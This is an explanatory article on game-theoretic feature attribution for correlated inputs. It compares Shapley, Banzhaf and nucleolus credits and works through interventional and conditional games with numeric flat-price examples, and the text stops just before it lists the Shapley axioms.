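# Shapley, Banzhaf and nucleolus attributions for correlated input features

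## How dividing credit among features becomes a game

Feature attribution explains a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a number, which is its share of the credit for the model's output or accuracy. The full list of numbers is an *attribution*. A lender can use one to show an applicant which entries on a form lowered a credit score, and a developer can use one to discover that a model depends on a column it should ignore. Analysts usually compute attributions after training, without changing the model. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, count feature attributions among the common forms of explanation and warn that explanations can be "misleading, unstable, or manipulable".

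Many attribution methods use cooperative game theory, which studies how the members of a group can divide what they produce together. The Shapley value is the usual rule for the division, and the Banzhaf value and the nucleolus are two others. All three give the same numbers when every feature acts on its own and carries its own information. Features in real inputs usually interact or share information, and the rules can then give different numbers.

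### From a model to a game

A model might predict the price of a flat from its floor area, its number of rooms and a score for its district. Area and number of rooms both measure size, so they are correlated. Someone who knows that a flat has six rooms can guess that it is large.

In a linear model, the product of each feature and its coefficient is an obvious but limited attribution, as *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) shows. These products implicitly compare the flat with one that has zero area and zero rooms, which is not a sensible reference. The method also does not extend to tree ensembles and neural networks, which have no single coefficient per feature. And when inputs are strongly correlated, quite different coefficients can predict equally well, so even in a linear model the split between area and rooms is partly an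 accident of the fit.

The alternative is to keep the model's parameters fixed and record how its output changes as features are added and removed. Chen and colleagues compare this with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day. Someone who knew the profit for every combination of employees could work out how much each one adds.

With features in the place of employees, a *coalition* is a set of features that the analyst treats as known while treating the others as removed. The *worth* of a coalition S, written v(S), is a number such as the model's expected output when only S is known. The *game* is the function v that gives every coalition its worth. Chen and colleagues stress that to turn a trained model into a game, somebody has to decide what the worth measures and what the model receives in place of a removed feature. The number of coalitions grows from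 8 with three features to 32,768 with fifteen.

Here is an illustrative game for the flats. Each worth is the percentage of the variation in prices that the model predicts when only those features are known. (The last column comes into play further down.)

| Coalition | Worth | Interaction dividend |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | – |
| area | 60 | 60 |
| rooms | 50 | 50 |
| district | 10 | 10 |
| area, rooms | 65 | −45 |
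| area, district | 80 | +10 |
| rooms, district | 68 | +8 |
| area, rooms, district | 85 | −8 |

The *marginal contribution* of a feature is the change in worth when it joins a coalition. For the number of rooms, it is 50 when nothing else is known, 58 when only the district is known, and 5 when the area is known, with or without the district. Because these values differ so much, it is unclear whether the number of rooms is an important feature of this model.

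Two simple ways of assigning credit don't add up to the 85 points being divided. If each feature gets its worth alone, the credits total 120. If each gets its *leave-one-out contribution*, meaning its marginal contribution to all the others together, the credits are 17 for area, 5 for rooms and 20 for district, for a total of 42. The requirement that the credits sum to the worth of all features together is called *efficiency*.

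The same gap appears in real data. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, predicted the quality of about 6,500 wines from ten chemical measurements. Citric acidity was one of the best predictors on its own, but its leave-one-out contribution made it look irrelevant, mostly because volatile acidity carries much of the same information. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) notes that treating shared signal as redundancy suits feature selection, where the goal is to drop columns, but in attribution it can leave an informative feature with little or no credit.

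### What the worth can measure

*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes games about a single prediction, the variance of predictions, and predictive loss.

In a game about one prediction, v(S) is the model's expected output for a particular case when only the features in S are known. Subtracting the baseline, which is the expected output when no features are known, gives the empty coalition a value of zero. For example, a language model scores the sentiment of film reviews between −1 and 1. The sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" scores 0.812 and the baseline is 0.536, which leaves a difference of 0.276 to divide among the words.

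A variance game covers a whole population, and v(S) is the variance of the model's predictions when only the features in S carry information. The attribution describes what makes predictions differ between flats and does not use the true prices.

They do in a predictive-loss game, where v(S) is the drop in expected error when S becomes known. The flat example is a game of this kind, with squared error. So is the SAGE method, introduced in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020). *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), a broader catalogue, adds games for the loss on a single labelled example and shows that averaging these over the data gives the predictive-loss game.

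The same model can leave a lot of credit to divide in one of these games and none in another. Delbianco and Tohmé (2026) trained a gradient-boosting model to forecast the size of retail orders in *Stability Bands for Feature Attribution*. On later orders, it did slightly worse than guessing the average every time (a test R² of −0.033). Its forecasts vary from order to order, so the variance game has plenty of credit to divide, while a predictive-loss game on the same orders would have none. Delbianco and Tohmé say that their attributions describe the fitted model, not how customers order.

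The game is defined before anyone picks an allocation rule. In *Beyond Shapley Values*, Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) insist on separating these two decisions, since "an allocation cannot correct a poorly chosen value function", and they rank the choice of rule as less important. They may well be right, but the rule still matters. In the flat example, the marginal contributions of rooms range from 5 to 58 even though the game is completely fixed.

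### Interaction dividends

The *interaction dividend* d(T), or Harsanyi dividend, is the part of the worth that appears only when all the features of a set T are present. The computation runs upwards from the smallest sets. A single feature's dividend is its worth alone. For a larger set, take its worth and subtract the dividends of all the smaller sets inside it:

$$d(T) = v(T) - \sum_{R \subsetneq T} d(R)$$

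Area and rooms together are worth 65, and their separate dividends are 60 and 50, so d(area, rooms) = 65 − 60 − 50 = −45. The same calculation gives 80 − 60 − 10 = +10 for area with district and 68 − 50 − 10 = +8 for rooms with district. The dividends of these three pairs and the three single features sum to 93, so the dividend for all three features together is 85 − 93 = −8. The dividends of all subsets of a coalition, including the coalition itself, sum to its worth, so the dividends contain the same information as the game, organized by which features are jointly responsible.

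If a pair of features has a positive dividend, the two are *complements*. They are worth more together than the sum of their separate worths, so each adds more when the other is known. If the dividend is negative, they are *substitutes*, and each adds less. Rooms are worth 50 alone but add only 5 once the area is known, because the pair's dividend is −45. In larger coalitions, the dividends of larger sets also count. The triple's dividend is −8 because knowing the district makes area more useful by 10 points and rooms more useful by 8, but makes the two together more useful by only 10 rather than 18, since the two gains largely overlap.

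The same is true of words. In the film review, "but" lowers the score on its own, yet Fumagalli and colleagues measured strong positive interactions between "bad" and "but" and between "but" and "enjoyable".

### Correlation and interaction are different things

A dividend for two or more features can come from statistical dependence in the data, such as large flats having more rooms, or from interaction in the model's function, such as an extra square metre adding more to the price in one district than in another. Either can occur without the other.

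To illustrate interaction without dependence, Fumagalli and colleagues use three independent features with mean zero and the function x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. In the game for one prediction, each term of the formula is one dividend. At the input (1, 1, 1), the output is 5, the sum of five dividends of 1. The marginal contribution of x₁ is 1 on its own, 2 once x₂ is known, and 3 once both other features are known. The sign of a dividend in this game depends on the input as well as the model. At (1, −1, 1), the term x₁x₂ equals −1, so x₁ and x₂ change from complements to substitutes.

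Less intuitively, dependence between features can produce a nonzero dividend even without interaction. In an example from König and colleagues, a student gets 4 exam points for doing the homework and another 4 for studying at least ten hours, with no interaction between the two. Half the students do the homework, half study at least ten hours, and three quarters do both or neither. Each habit alone explains 9 of the variance in points, and both together explain 12, so the dividend is 12 − 9 − 9 = −6. It is negative, making the habits substitutes, only because they tend to occur together.

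Dependence can also make features complements. If the second feature is attendance at a review session, worth 2 points, and the students who skip the homework tend to attend, attendance alone predicts nothing because its benefit exactly offsets the loss from the missing homework. Homework alone predicts 2.25 and the two together predict 3, a dividend of +0.75. Something similar happens in the wine data. Sugar raises density, but the two have opposite effects on quality, so neither effect shows clearly until both are known.

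Features that overlap and push the prediction the same way can be substitutes in one game and complements in another. Delbianco and Tohmé study a variance game that holds removed features at a fixed baseline. For a linear model with coefficients βᵢ and covariances σᵢⱼ, they prove that a single feature has the dividend βᵢ²σᵢᵢ, a pair has 2βᵢβⱼσᵢⱼ, and larger sets have none. For the homework example, this formula gives worths of 4, 4 and 12 and a dividend of +4, so the substitutes become complements even though the data and the model are the same. König and colleagues use a conditional game, which infers a removed feature from the known ones, so homework alone already accounts for much of what studying would add. With a fixed baseline (the simplest interventional game), homework alone adds only its own effect. Because the two effects rise and fall together, letting both vary produces more variance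 than the sum of their separate variances.

That extra variance can be large. Delbianco and Tohmé fitted a linear model of the logarithm of price to 807 mobile phones. Customer rating alone accounts for 0.300 of the variance of the predictions and storage alone for 0.160. Their joint dividend is 0.186, more than storage accounts for by itself. The model has no interaction term, so this dividend comes entirely from correlation.

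Interaction and dependence can also cancel. König and colleagues compare X₁ + X₂, where the features are uncorrelated, with X₁ + X₂ + √6·X₁X₂, where their correlation is 0.5. In both cases, each feature alone predicts half of the variance and the two together predict all of it. The dividend is therefore zero both times, but in the second case it is the sum of +0.26 from interaction and −0.26 from dependence. Because the worths are identical, any rule that uses only the worths must assign the same credits in both cases. To tell the cases apart, König and colleagues have to use information from outside the game. They fit the best purely additive model and count what it fails to explain as interaction.

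### Three rules and two meanings of "stable"

The Shapley value gives each feature its average marginal contribution over all the orders in which the features could join. The Banzhaf value averages a feature's marginal contributions over all coalitions of the other features with equal weight, and its credits need not add up to the worth of all features together. The nucleolus is the efficient attribution that makes the largest shortfall between a coalition's worth and its credit as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on.

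Research on these rules uses the word "stable" in two senses. *Coalitional stability* means that every group of features gets at least as much credit as it is worth on its own. Delbianco and Tohmé use this sense when they ask whether a group could object to an attribution. Overlap between features can make this impossible. Area alone is worth 60 points and rooms alone 50, so a total of 85 cannot cover both. *Numerical stability* means that an attribution changes little when the data, the model or the sampled coalitions change a little. Delbianco and Tohmé also test for this, by refitting their phone model on 50 resampled data sets and measuring how far the shares move. An attribution can have one kind of stability without the other. For example, an equal split of the 85 points changes only when the total does, but it gives area 28 points when area alone is worth 60.

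## What removing a feature means when features are correlated

A trained model needs a value for every input, so the features that a coalition leaves out have to be filled in. The two most common ways of doing this give the same game when features are independent but different games when they are correlated. A feature can then get a large credit in one game and none in the other.

### Three ways to fill in a removed feature

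Let f be the model and x the input whose prediction needs explaining. For a coalition S, x_S stands for the known values and S̄ for the removed features. X is a random case from the data, and b is a fixed reference input. The three games are:

$$\text{baseline:}\quad v(S) = f(x_S, b_{\bar S}) - f(b)$$

$$\text{interventional:}\quad v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})] - E[f(X)]$$

$$\text{conditional:}\quad v(S) = E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S] - E[f(X)]$$

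The baseline game is the easiest to compute, but its attributions depend heavily on the choice of b. Chen and colleagues give the example of a linear model that uses height, weight and gender, with a baseline of all zeros. Being male gets a credit of 0 if male is coded as 0, and −10 if it is coded as 1, although the two models make identical predictions. The choice of baseline can also be useful. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) suggests giving a rejected loan applicant a baseline with their own age, so that all the credit goes to things they could change.

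The interventional game averages the baseline game over baselines drawn from the data. It ignores the known values when it fills in the others. The conditional game uses only values that are plausible given the known ones. Suppose an analyst knows that a flat has six rooms and removes its area. The interventional game tries the areas of all flats in the data, including studios, while the conditional game tries only the areas that six-room flats have. (Many papers call the interventional game "marginal" and the conditional game "observational".)

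If the features are independent, knowing x_S does not change the distribution of the removed features, so both expectations average over the same values. The interventional and conditional games are therefore the same, as Sundararajan and Najmi prove.

Interventional games also differ in whether the analyst draws the removed features jointly, which keeps the correlations between them, or independently, which doesn't. Sundararajan and Najmi take the product x₁x₂ of two features that are either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability. The average output is 0.5 with joint draws and 0.25 with independent draws. At the input (1, 1), where the output is 1, that leaves 0.5 to divide between the two features with joint draws and 0.75 with independent draws.

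### An unused feature that gets credit

The simplest case in which the two games differ is a model that ignores one of its inputs. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, where both features are Gaussian with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. Given only x₂, the expected value of x₁ is ρx₂, which is the worth of x₂ alone in the conditional game. In the interventional game, its worth is zero because x₂ has no effect on the output. The table shows both games for ρ = 0.8, x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1.

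| Game | Worth of x₁ | Worth of x₂ | Worth of both | Credit of x₁ | Credit of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| interventional | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| conditional | 2 | 0.8 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

The credits are Shapley values. In the conditional game, x₂ adds ρx₂ if it joins first and nothing if x₁ is already there, so its average is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\rho x_2 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 - x_1) = \frac{\rho x_2}{2}$$

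This is a special case of a formula in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) for any linear model β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ with two such features. The conditional credit of x₂ is β₂x₂ + (ρ/2)(β₁x₂ − β₂x₁), and its interventional credit is β₂x₂.

The Banzhaf value gives the same credits, since with two features it also averages these two marginal contributions with weights of one half. The nucleolus gives them too, because it makes the larger of the two features' shortfalls (worth minus credit) as small as possible. In the conditional game, the worths of the single features sum to 2.8 and the credits must sum to 2, so the shortfalls total 0.8. The larger one is smallest when both are 0.4, which again gives credits of 1.6 and 0.4. In the interventional game, the shortfalls total zero and the credits are 2 and 0. All three rules agree in both games, so the disagreement about x₂'s credit comes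 entirely from the choice of game.

### The case for the interventional game

Its supporters start from the intuition that a feature the model doesn't use should get no credit. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on ten measurements from each of 442 patients to predict how their diabetes would progress. The fitting method, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero, left only three features with nonzero coefficients. The conditional game still gave credit to the seven unused features. An auditor could therefore see credit given to a sensitive feature that the model doesn't use and wrongly conclude that the model relied on it.

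In an interventional game, a feature the model doesn't use has Shapley and Banzhaf values of zero. *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* (2023) proves that such a feature adds nothing to any coalition, whatever the data look like. The same proof applies to the conditional game only if the unused feature is independent of the others.

Conditional credits can also have the wrong sign. Sundararajan and Najmi use the function 100x + y on data with three equally common cases, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Raising y always raises the output, yet when x = 1, the Shapley credit of y in the conditional game is about +16.1 at y = 0 and −7.9 at y = 1. This happens because y = 0 occurs only together with x = 1, so a low y indicates a high output.

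Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the interventional game with an argument about causes. They distinguish the features of a real object from the numbers that someone enters into the model. Floor area and number of rooms go together in real flats, but a user can type in any pair of numbers, and only the typed numbers cause the output. To find out what one number does, one should set it and leave the distribution of the others alone. In the notation that Judea Pearl introduced for interventions, this gives

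$$E[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$$

where Y is the model's output. The right-hand side is the expectation in the interventional game. An analyst can compute it without knowing how real areas and room counts influence each other.

Janzing and colleagues directed their argument at SHAP, the best-known software for Shapley attributions. SHAP is based on a 2017 paper by Lundberg and Lee that defined the conditional game and used the interventional one as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation is the right quantity, and that researchers who try to bring it closer to the conditional game are making it worse.

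Rozenfeld goes further and calls the conditional approach "fundamentally flawed". With two features, its Shapley values average the credits from two opposite causal assumptions. If x₁ causes x₂, then x₁ should join first, and the credits in the example above are 2 and 0. If x₂ causes x₁, then x₂ should join first, and the credits are 1.2 and 0.8. The conditional approach gives the average, 1.6 and 0.4, even if neither feature causes the other. This is a good reason not to read conditional credits as causal effects, but a weaker objection if the goal is only to learn what each feature reveals about the output.

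### The case for the conditional game

Rozenfeld names two papers on the other side, one by Aas, Jullum and Løland and one by Frye and colleagues, *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020). The main objection on this side is that the interventional game runs the model on impossible inputs. If the features are age and possession of a driving licence, the game will eventually combine an age under 16 with a licence. The training data contain no such person, and the model's output for that input may be arbitrary, but it is still included in the average.

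According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Aas and colleagues argued that the interventional approach produces implausibly large credits for highly correlated features in risk management. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are always equal, the model 51x₁ − 50x₂ makes the same predictions on real data as the model x₁. At x₁ = x₂ = 2, the interventional credits are 102 and −100 for the first model and 2 and 0 for the second. The conditional credits are 1 and 1 for both models.

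A positive argument for the conditional game is that its expectation is the best guess of the model's output, in squared error, for someone who knows only the features in S. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) proves a version of this for agents that choose actions. Among all the ways of acting on only the known features, the conditional average departs least from the agent's original behaviour, so it is a natural way to define what the agent would do if it didn't know the rest.

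Supporters of this view can see credit for an unused feature as useful. If a lender's model leaves out a protected characteristic but uses close proxies for it, the characteristic's interventional credit is zero, while its conditional credit shows that the decisions are correlated with it. Chen and colleagues mention a real model that predicts mortality without using body mass index. The conditional Shapley values still give the index high importance because it correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model does use.

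### True to the model, true to the data, or true to the causes

The two sides are partly answering different questions. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that neither game is better in general. They describe the interventional game as true to the model and the conditional game as true to the data. In their tests, the interventional game did better on credit risk, and the conditional game did better on gene expression in patients with a blood cancer. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) reports that the conditional values found more of the genuine underlying variables in the gene expression problem.

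The right way to remove a feature seems to depend on the question. A developer who wants to know which column to fix needs the interventional game, since changing a column the model doesn't use won't affect its output. A biologist using the model to find genes that carry information about a disease cares little which of two correlated genes the fitting procedure picked. But a rejected applicant may have a different kind of question: what would happen if she earned more, which would also change her savings and perhaps her address? To answer that, the analyst has to know how a change in one feature causes changes in the others.

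Several methods use such knowledge, at different steps of the attribution. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) changes how the game assigns worth. It replaces conditioning with interventions on the features in the real world, so setting a feature changes its effects but not its causes. In the two-feature example, if x₁ causes x₂, setting x₂ does not change x₁, so the worth of x₂ is zero and the credits are 2 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. If x₂ causes x₁ and the two have no common cause, the worth of x₂ is 0.8 and the credits are 1.6 for x₁ and 0.4 for x₂.

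Asymmetric Shapley values, which Frye and colleagues proposed in a separate paper, keep the conditional game but change the rule, averaging only over orders in which causes join before their effects. If x₂ causes x₁, the attributions are 1.2 and 0.8. An analyst can also combine the two changes.

Causal versions of the game require the analyst to know the causal structure, and Chen and colleagues say that nobody does in the vast majority of applications. They therefore prefer the interventional and conditional games in practice. Research on causal versions continues, however. *cc-Shapley* (2026) measures how informative one feature is about the outcome after an intervention on the others. It notes that these quantities are harder to obtain than ordinary conditional expectations, which a model can learn from data, and identifies cases in which the two match.

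### The critique by Kumar and colleagues

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) calls the choice between the two games a catch-22, and uses the dispute to argue from four premises against using Shapley values to measure feature importance at all.

Common software mostly limits analysts to the conditional and the interventional game, but other options exist. An analyst could use a fixed baseline or a causal game, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* mentions another alternative, which computes the interventional quantity using only realistic combinations of values. Kumar and colleagues could answer that every alternative requires the analyst to make more assumptions, and they say that repairs bring in "further complexity, such as the need for causal reasoning".

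The conditional game requires a model of the data as well as the model being explained. With d features there are 2^d coalitions, each with its own conditional distribution. How much this requirement matters depends on how well one can estimate those distributions.

*The conditional game makes credit depend on which features count as players.* Kumar and colleagues add a copy C of a feature B to a data set that also contains A. The copy brings no new information, but it changes the Shapley value of A from

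$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,v(A) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[v(AB) - v(B)] \quad\text{to}\quad \tfrac{1}{3}\,v(A) + \tfrac{2}{3}\,[v(AB) - v(B)]$$

because A now comes before both copies in only a third of the orders. In the example of the flats, take just area (worth 60) and rooms (worth 50), which are worth 65 together. Their Shapley values are 37.5 and 27.5. If the number of rooms appears twice, area drops to 30 and each copy gets 17.5, so rooms now have 35 in total. Kumar and colleagues point out that if B is a sensitive feature and C a harmless-looking one that matches it perfectly, two fairness audits of what is effectively the same model can report different numbers.

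One reply is to use asymmetric Shapley values, which give the copy no credit if it is known to be an effect of the original. Kumar and colleagues regard this as a further weakness, because the result then depends on how much the analyst knows. Chen and colleagues reply that the problem isn't specific to Shapley values, since the coefficients of a linear model have it too. That is fair, but showing that other methods share the problem does little to solve it. At the least, an analyst should list the players along with their credits.

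The same point undermines one objection to the conditional game, Sundararajan and Najmi's claim that it violates linearity. Linearity requires the credits for a sum of two models to equal the sum of the credits for each. In their example, y gets 22.5 for the model y² and 0 for the model x, but 13.25 for y² + x. However, they treat y² and x as models with only one feature each. With both features as players throughout, y gets 11.25 for y² and 2 for x, which add up to 13.25.

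*The interventional game depends on how the model behaves on inputs unlike its training data.* Kumar and colleagues imagine a data set with two Gaussian features and a third that is their product. Removing the third feature while keeping the other two almost always creates a row in which the third value is not the product of the others. They cite work by Hooker and Mentch showing that methods of this kind are highly sensitive to how a model extrapolates. They also cite an attack by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate illegally on realistic inputs but behave differently on the unrealistic inputs that the SHAP software generates. The resulting attributions made the models look fair.

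Rozenfeld answers that sparse data and poor extrapolation are practical problems, which better data or models can at least partly fix, whereas he considers the conditional game wrong in principle. This is a reasonable answer for a developer debugging her own model. The attack by Slack and colleagues is more serious for a regulator examining a model someone else built, because the builder has a reason to exploit the unrealistic inputs.

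Kumar and colleagues conclude that people should avoid these attributions except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation. Some of their objections don't involve correlation, such as that Shapley values are a poor match for what people want from an explanation. Another such objection comes from *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), which proves that for some functions of true-or-false inputs, a feature that appears in no minimal rule explaining the prediction can have a larger Shapley value than one that does.

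The four premises concern the game, except for the arithmetic of the copied feature, so replacing the Shapley value with the Banzhaf value or the nucleolus would not address them.

### Why conditional distributions are hard to estimate

Estimating an interventional game requires little computation. The analyst takes some rows from the data, replaces the known features with their values from x, runs the model on each row and averages the outputs. The conditional game can't be estimated this way, and *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes this as a disadvantage compared with the interventional game.

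The direct approach averages the model's output over the rows that match x on the known features. With continuous features, x may be the only such row. If every value in x is unique in the data, any single feature identifies x, so every nonempty coalition has the same worth and all features get equal credit, whatever the model does. Sundararajan and Najmi note that a tiny amount of noise in the data is enough to cause this. Including near matches helps, but the credits they computed changed when they widened the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, and they found no clear way to choose the tolerance.

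The other approaches fit an additional model. Chen and colleagues review the main ones in their survey:

- Assume that the features follow a Gaussian distribution, which gives the conditional expectations of the features by formula. The results can be badly biased if the assumption is false.
- Train a generative model to produce realistic values for the removed features. This is flexible, but it is difficult to check the model for every coalition.
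- Train a surrogate model to reproduce the original model's output when some inputs are hidden. Frye and colleagues found this more accurate in practice than the generative model.
- Train a separate predictor for each coalition. This is expensive, and the result no longer explains the original model.

Outside simple synthetic data, nobody knows the true conditional expectations, so it is hard to say how far off any of these estimates are.

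A recent example shows how this plays out. El Hamdi, Charaabi and colleagues (2026), in *Corr-SHAP*, make two changes to the usual sampling of coalitions. The first concerns the game. They fit a Gaussian distribution to the features, with a correction that keeps the estimated correlations reliable in small samples, and replace removed features with their conditional means. The second change concerns only the sampling. For a feature i, they draw coalitions S of the other features with probability proportional to

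$$\frac{1}{|S|\,(d-|S|)} \cdot \frac{\exp(-\lambda\,\bar\rho(S))}{\binom{d-1}{|S|}}$$

where ρ̄(S) is the average absolute correlation within S and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Coalitions full of overlapping features therefore come up less often. The method then reweights the sampled marginal contributions so that the estimate still aims at the Shapley value. (As printed, the formula divides by zero for the empty coalition, which the Shapley value needs.)

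Corr-SHAP was compared with Kernel SHAP (the standard sampling method) and Leverage SHAP (a newer variant) on boosted decision trees. The table gives the median ratios of the credit sizes.

| Data | Cases | Features | Corr-SHAP / Kernel SHAP | Corr-SHAP / Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 768 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Heart disease | 303 | 13 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Synthetic, four features correlated at about 0.99 | 1,000 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
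| Synthetic, five features correlated at 0.85–0.90 | 2,000 | 15 | 1.00 | 0.72 |

El Hamdi and colleagues read this as evidence that their method keeps the overall scale of the credits while reducing the peaks that Leverage SHAP gives to a few features. But none of these ratios measures accuracy. Kernel SHAP estimates the interventional game, so matching its scale is little evidence that Corr-SHAP estimates the conditional game accurately. They report no errors against true conditional values, even for the synthetic data. They also claim that variance is substantially lower but give no figures for it.

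The default way of filling in features is also a problem for tree models, because a model's output at the average input generally differs from its average output. Suppose a tree outputs 1 when x₁ is positive and 0 otherwise, and take ρ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.25. The conditional mean of x₁ is 0.2, so Corr-SHAP would record an output of 1. But x₁ is positive in about 63% of such cases, so the true conditional expectation of the output is about 0.63. The proof of the error bound also has a gap, because it treats the estimator's mean as exactly equal to the Shapley value, while the paper describes the estimator as unbiased only in the limit of many samples.

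In the synthetic data with correlations near 0.99, the correct label depends on x₁ alone. Corr-SHAP spread the credit over the four correlated features, whereas the other methods gave most of it to x₁ or x₂. El Hamdi and colleagues call this concentration "feature collapse" and count it as a failure. By the standards of Janzing and colleagues, it would be correct for a model that mainly uses that one feature. The experiment therefore can't show which method is better unless we first decide which game the attributions should describe.

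### Comparing rules on the same game

The same difficulty affects any comparison between the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and the nucleolus. In the two-feature example, changing how features are removed moves the credit of x₂ from 0 to 0.4 under the same rule. Someone who compared Shapley values from an interventional program with a nucleolus from a conditional one would find the same gap and could easily mistake it for a difference between the rules.

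You often can't tell from a method's name which game it uses. Kumar and colleagues list Kernel SHAP as a method intended to compute the conditional game but which estimates the interventional one. They class Tree SHAP, a fast method for tree ensembles, as conditional. But *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* shows that the original version of Tree SHAP uses a third game, which depends on how the tree is built, so it can rank features differently for two trees that compute the same function.

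A fair comparison requires computing the worth of every coalition once, with the same features and the same method of filling in missing ones, and then applying each rule to those values. If this involves sampling coalitions or estimating conditional distributions, every rule should use the same estimates.

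## Averaging marginal contributions: the Shapley and Banzhaf values

In the flats example, the number of rooms can add from 5 to 58 points, depending on which other features are known. The Shapley and Banzhaf values both average these marginal contributions and differ only in how much weight each coalition gets.

### A random order and a fair coin

Let N be the set of all n features, and let mᵢ(S) be the marginal contribution of feature i to the coalition S. The Shapley value φᵢ and the Banzhaf value βᵢ are weighted sums over all coalitions S that don't contain i:

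$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,m_i(S)$$

$$\beta_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{m_i(S)}{2^{n-1}}$$

The Shapley weights are probabilities under a random ordering of the features. Suppose the features become known one at a time, with all n! orders equally likely, and each is credited with its marginal contribution to the ones before it. The members of S can come before i in |S|! orders, and the remaining features can follow it in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. The product of these two counts, divided by n!, is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i, so the Shapley value is the feature's expected marginal contribution.

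The Banzhaf value βᵢ is the expected marginal contribution of feature i to a random coalition, formed by tossing a fair coin for every other feature and including it if the coin lands heads. All 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions of the other features are therefore equally likely.

The Shapley and Banzhaf values can both be obtained from a formula in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The formula amounts to picking a number t between 0 and 1 and then including each of the other features independently with probability t. The result is the Banzhaf value if t is always ½, and the Shapley value if every t is equally likely. In the Shapley case, t can be read as the moment at which feature i arrives when all features arrive at independent random times within an hour. The Shapley value therefore gives real weight to situations in which almost none or almost all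 of the other features are known, whereas fixing t at ½ rarely produces such situations when there are many features.

### Both values for the flats

With three features there are six orders. The table shows what each feature adds in each of them.

| Order of arrival | Area | Rooms | District |
|---|---|---|---|
| area, rooms, district | 60 | 5 | 20 |
| area, district, rooms | 60 | 5 | 20 |
| rooms, area, district | 15 | 50 | 20 |
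| rooms, district, area | 17 | 50 | 18 |
| district, area, rooms | 70 | 5 | 10 |
| district, rooms, area | 17 | 58 | 10 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **39.8** | **28.8** | **16.3** |

Every row sums to 85, because the three features together always take the worth from 0 to 85. The averages therefore also sum to 85. The same reasoning works for any game, so the Shapley value is always efficient.

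The Banzhaf value of area is its average marginal contribution to the four coalitions of the other features. Area adds 60 to the empty coalition, 15 to rooms, 70 to district, and 17 to rooms and district together, for an average of 40.5. The same calculation gives 29.5 for rooms and 17 for district. The three values total 87, 2 points more than the 85 available to divide.

A quicker way to compute the Banzhaf value of area is to subtract the average worth of the four coalitions without it, 32, from the average worth of the four that contain it, 72.5, which again gives 40.5. Liu, Witter and colleagues (2024) prove in *Kernel Banzhaf* that the Banzhaf values are also the coefficients of a least-squares fit. The fit approximates the worths by adding up one number per feature, and it weights every coalition equally.

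### Which coalitions count when there are ten features

The two rules give similar values for the flats because three features leave little room for them to differ. Each feature can join only four coalitions of the other two, compared with 512 coalitions of the other nine when there are ten features.

| Other features known | Coalitions of each size | Shapley weight per size | Banzhaf weight per size | Shapley weight per coalition | Banzhaf weight per coalition |
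|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 9 | 1 | 10% | 0.2% | 10% | 0.2% |
| 1 or 8 | 9 | 10% | 1.8% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| 2 or 7 | 36 | 10% | 7.0% | 0.28% | 0.2% |
| 3 or 6 | 84 | 10% | 16.4% | 0.12% | 0.2% |
| 4 or 5 | 126 | 10% | 24.6% | 0.08% | 0.2% |

As *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) explains, the Shapley value gives equal weight to each coalition size, while the Banzhaf value gives equal weight to each coalition. With ten features, a feature's worth alone and its leave-one-out contribution together get 20% of the weight in its Shapley value but only 0.4% in its Banzhaf value. Its contributions to coalitions of three to six other features get 40% of the weight in the Shapley value and 82% in the Banzhaf value.

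The difference in weighting matters for overlapping features, because such a feature adds most when its substitutes are missing. Suppose a feature has four perfect substitutes and contributes only if none of them is known. In a random order, as used for the Shapley value, it comes before all four with probability 1/5. If a coin toss decides whether each other feature is included, as for the Banzhaf value, all four are missing with probability 1/16. With only one substitute, both probabilities are ½.

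*Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such rules, describes the weights as an assumption about which coalitions are more likely or more relevant. I think that is the right way to see them. If a model's users nearly always have most of the inputs, large coalitions are the relevant ones, and neither rule was designed for that case.

### Shapley's four axioms

The usual argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

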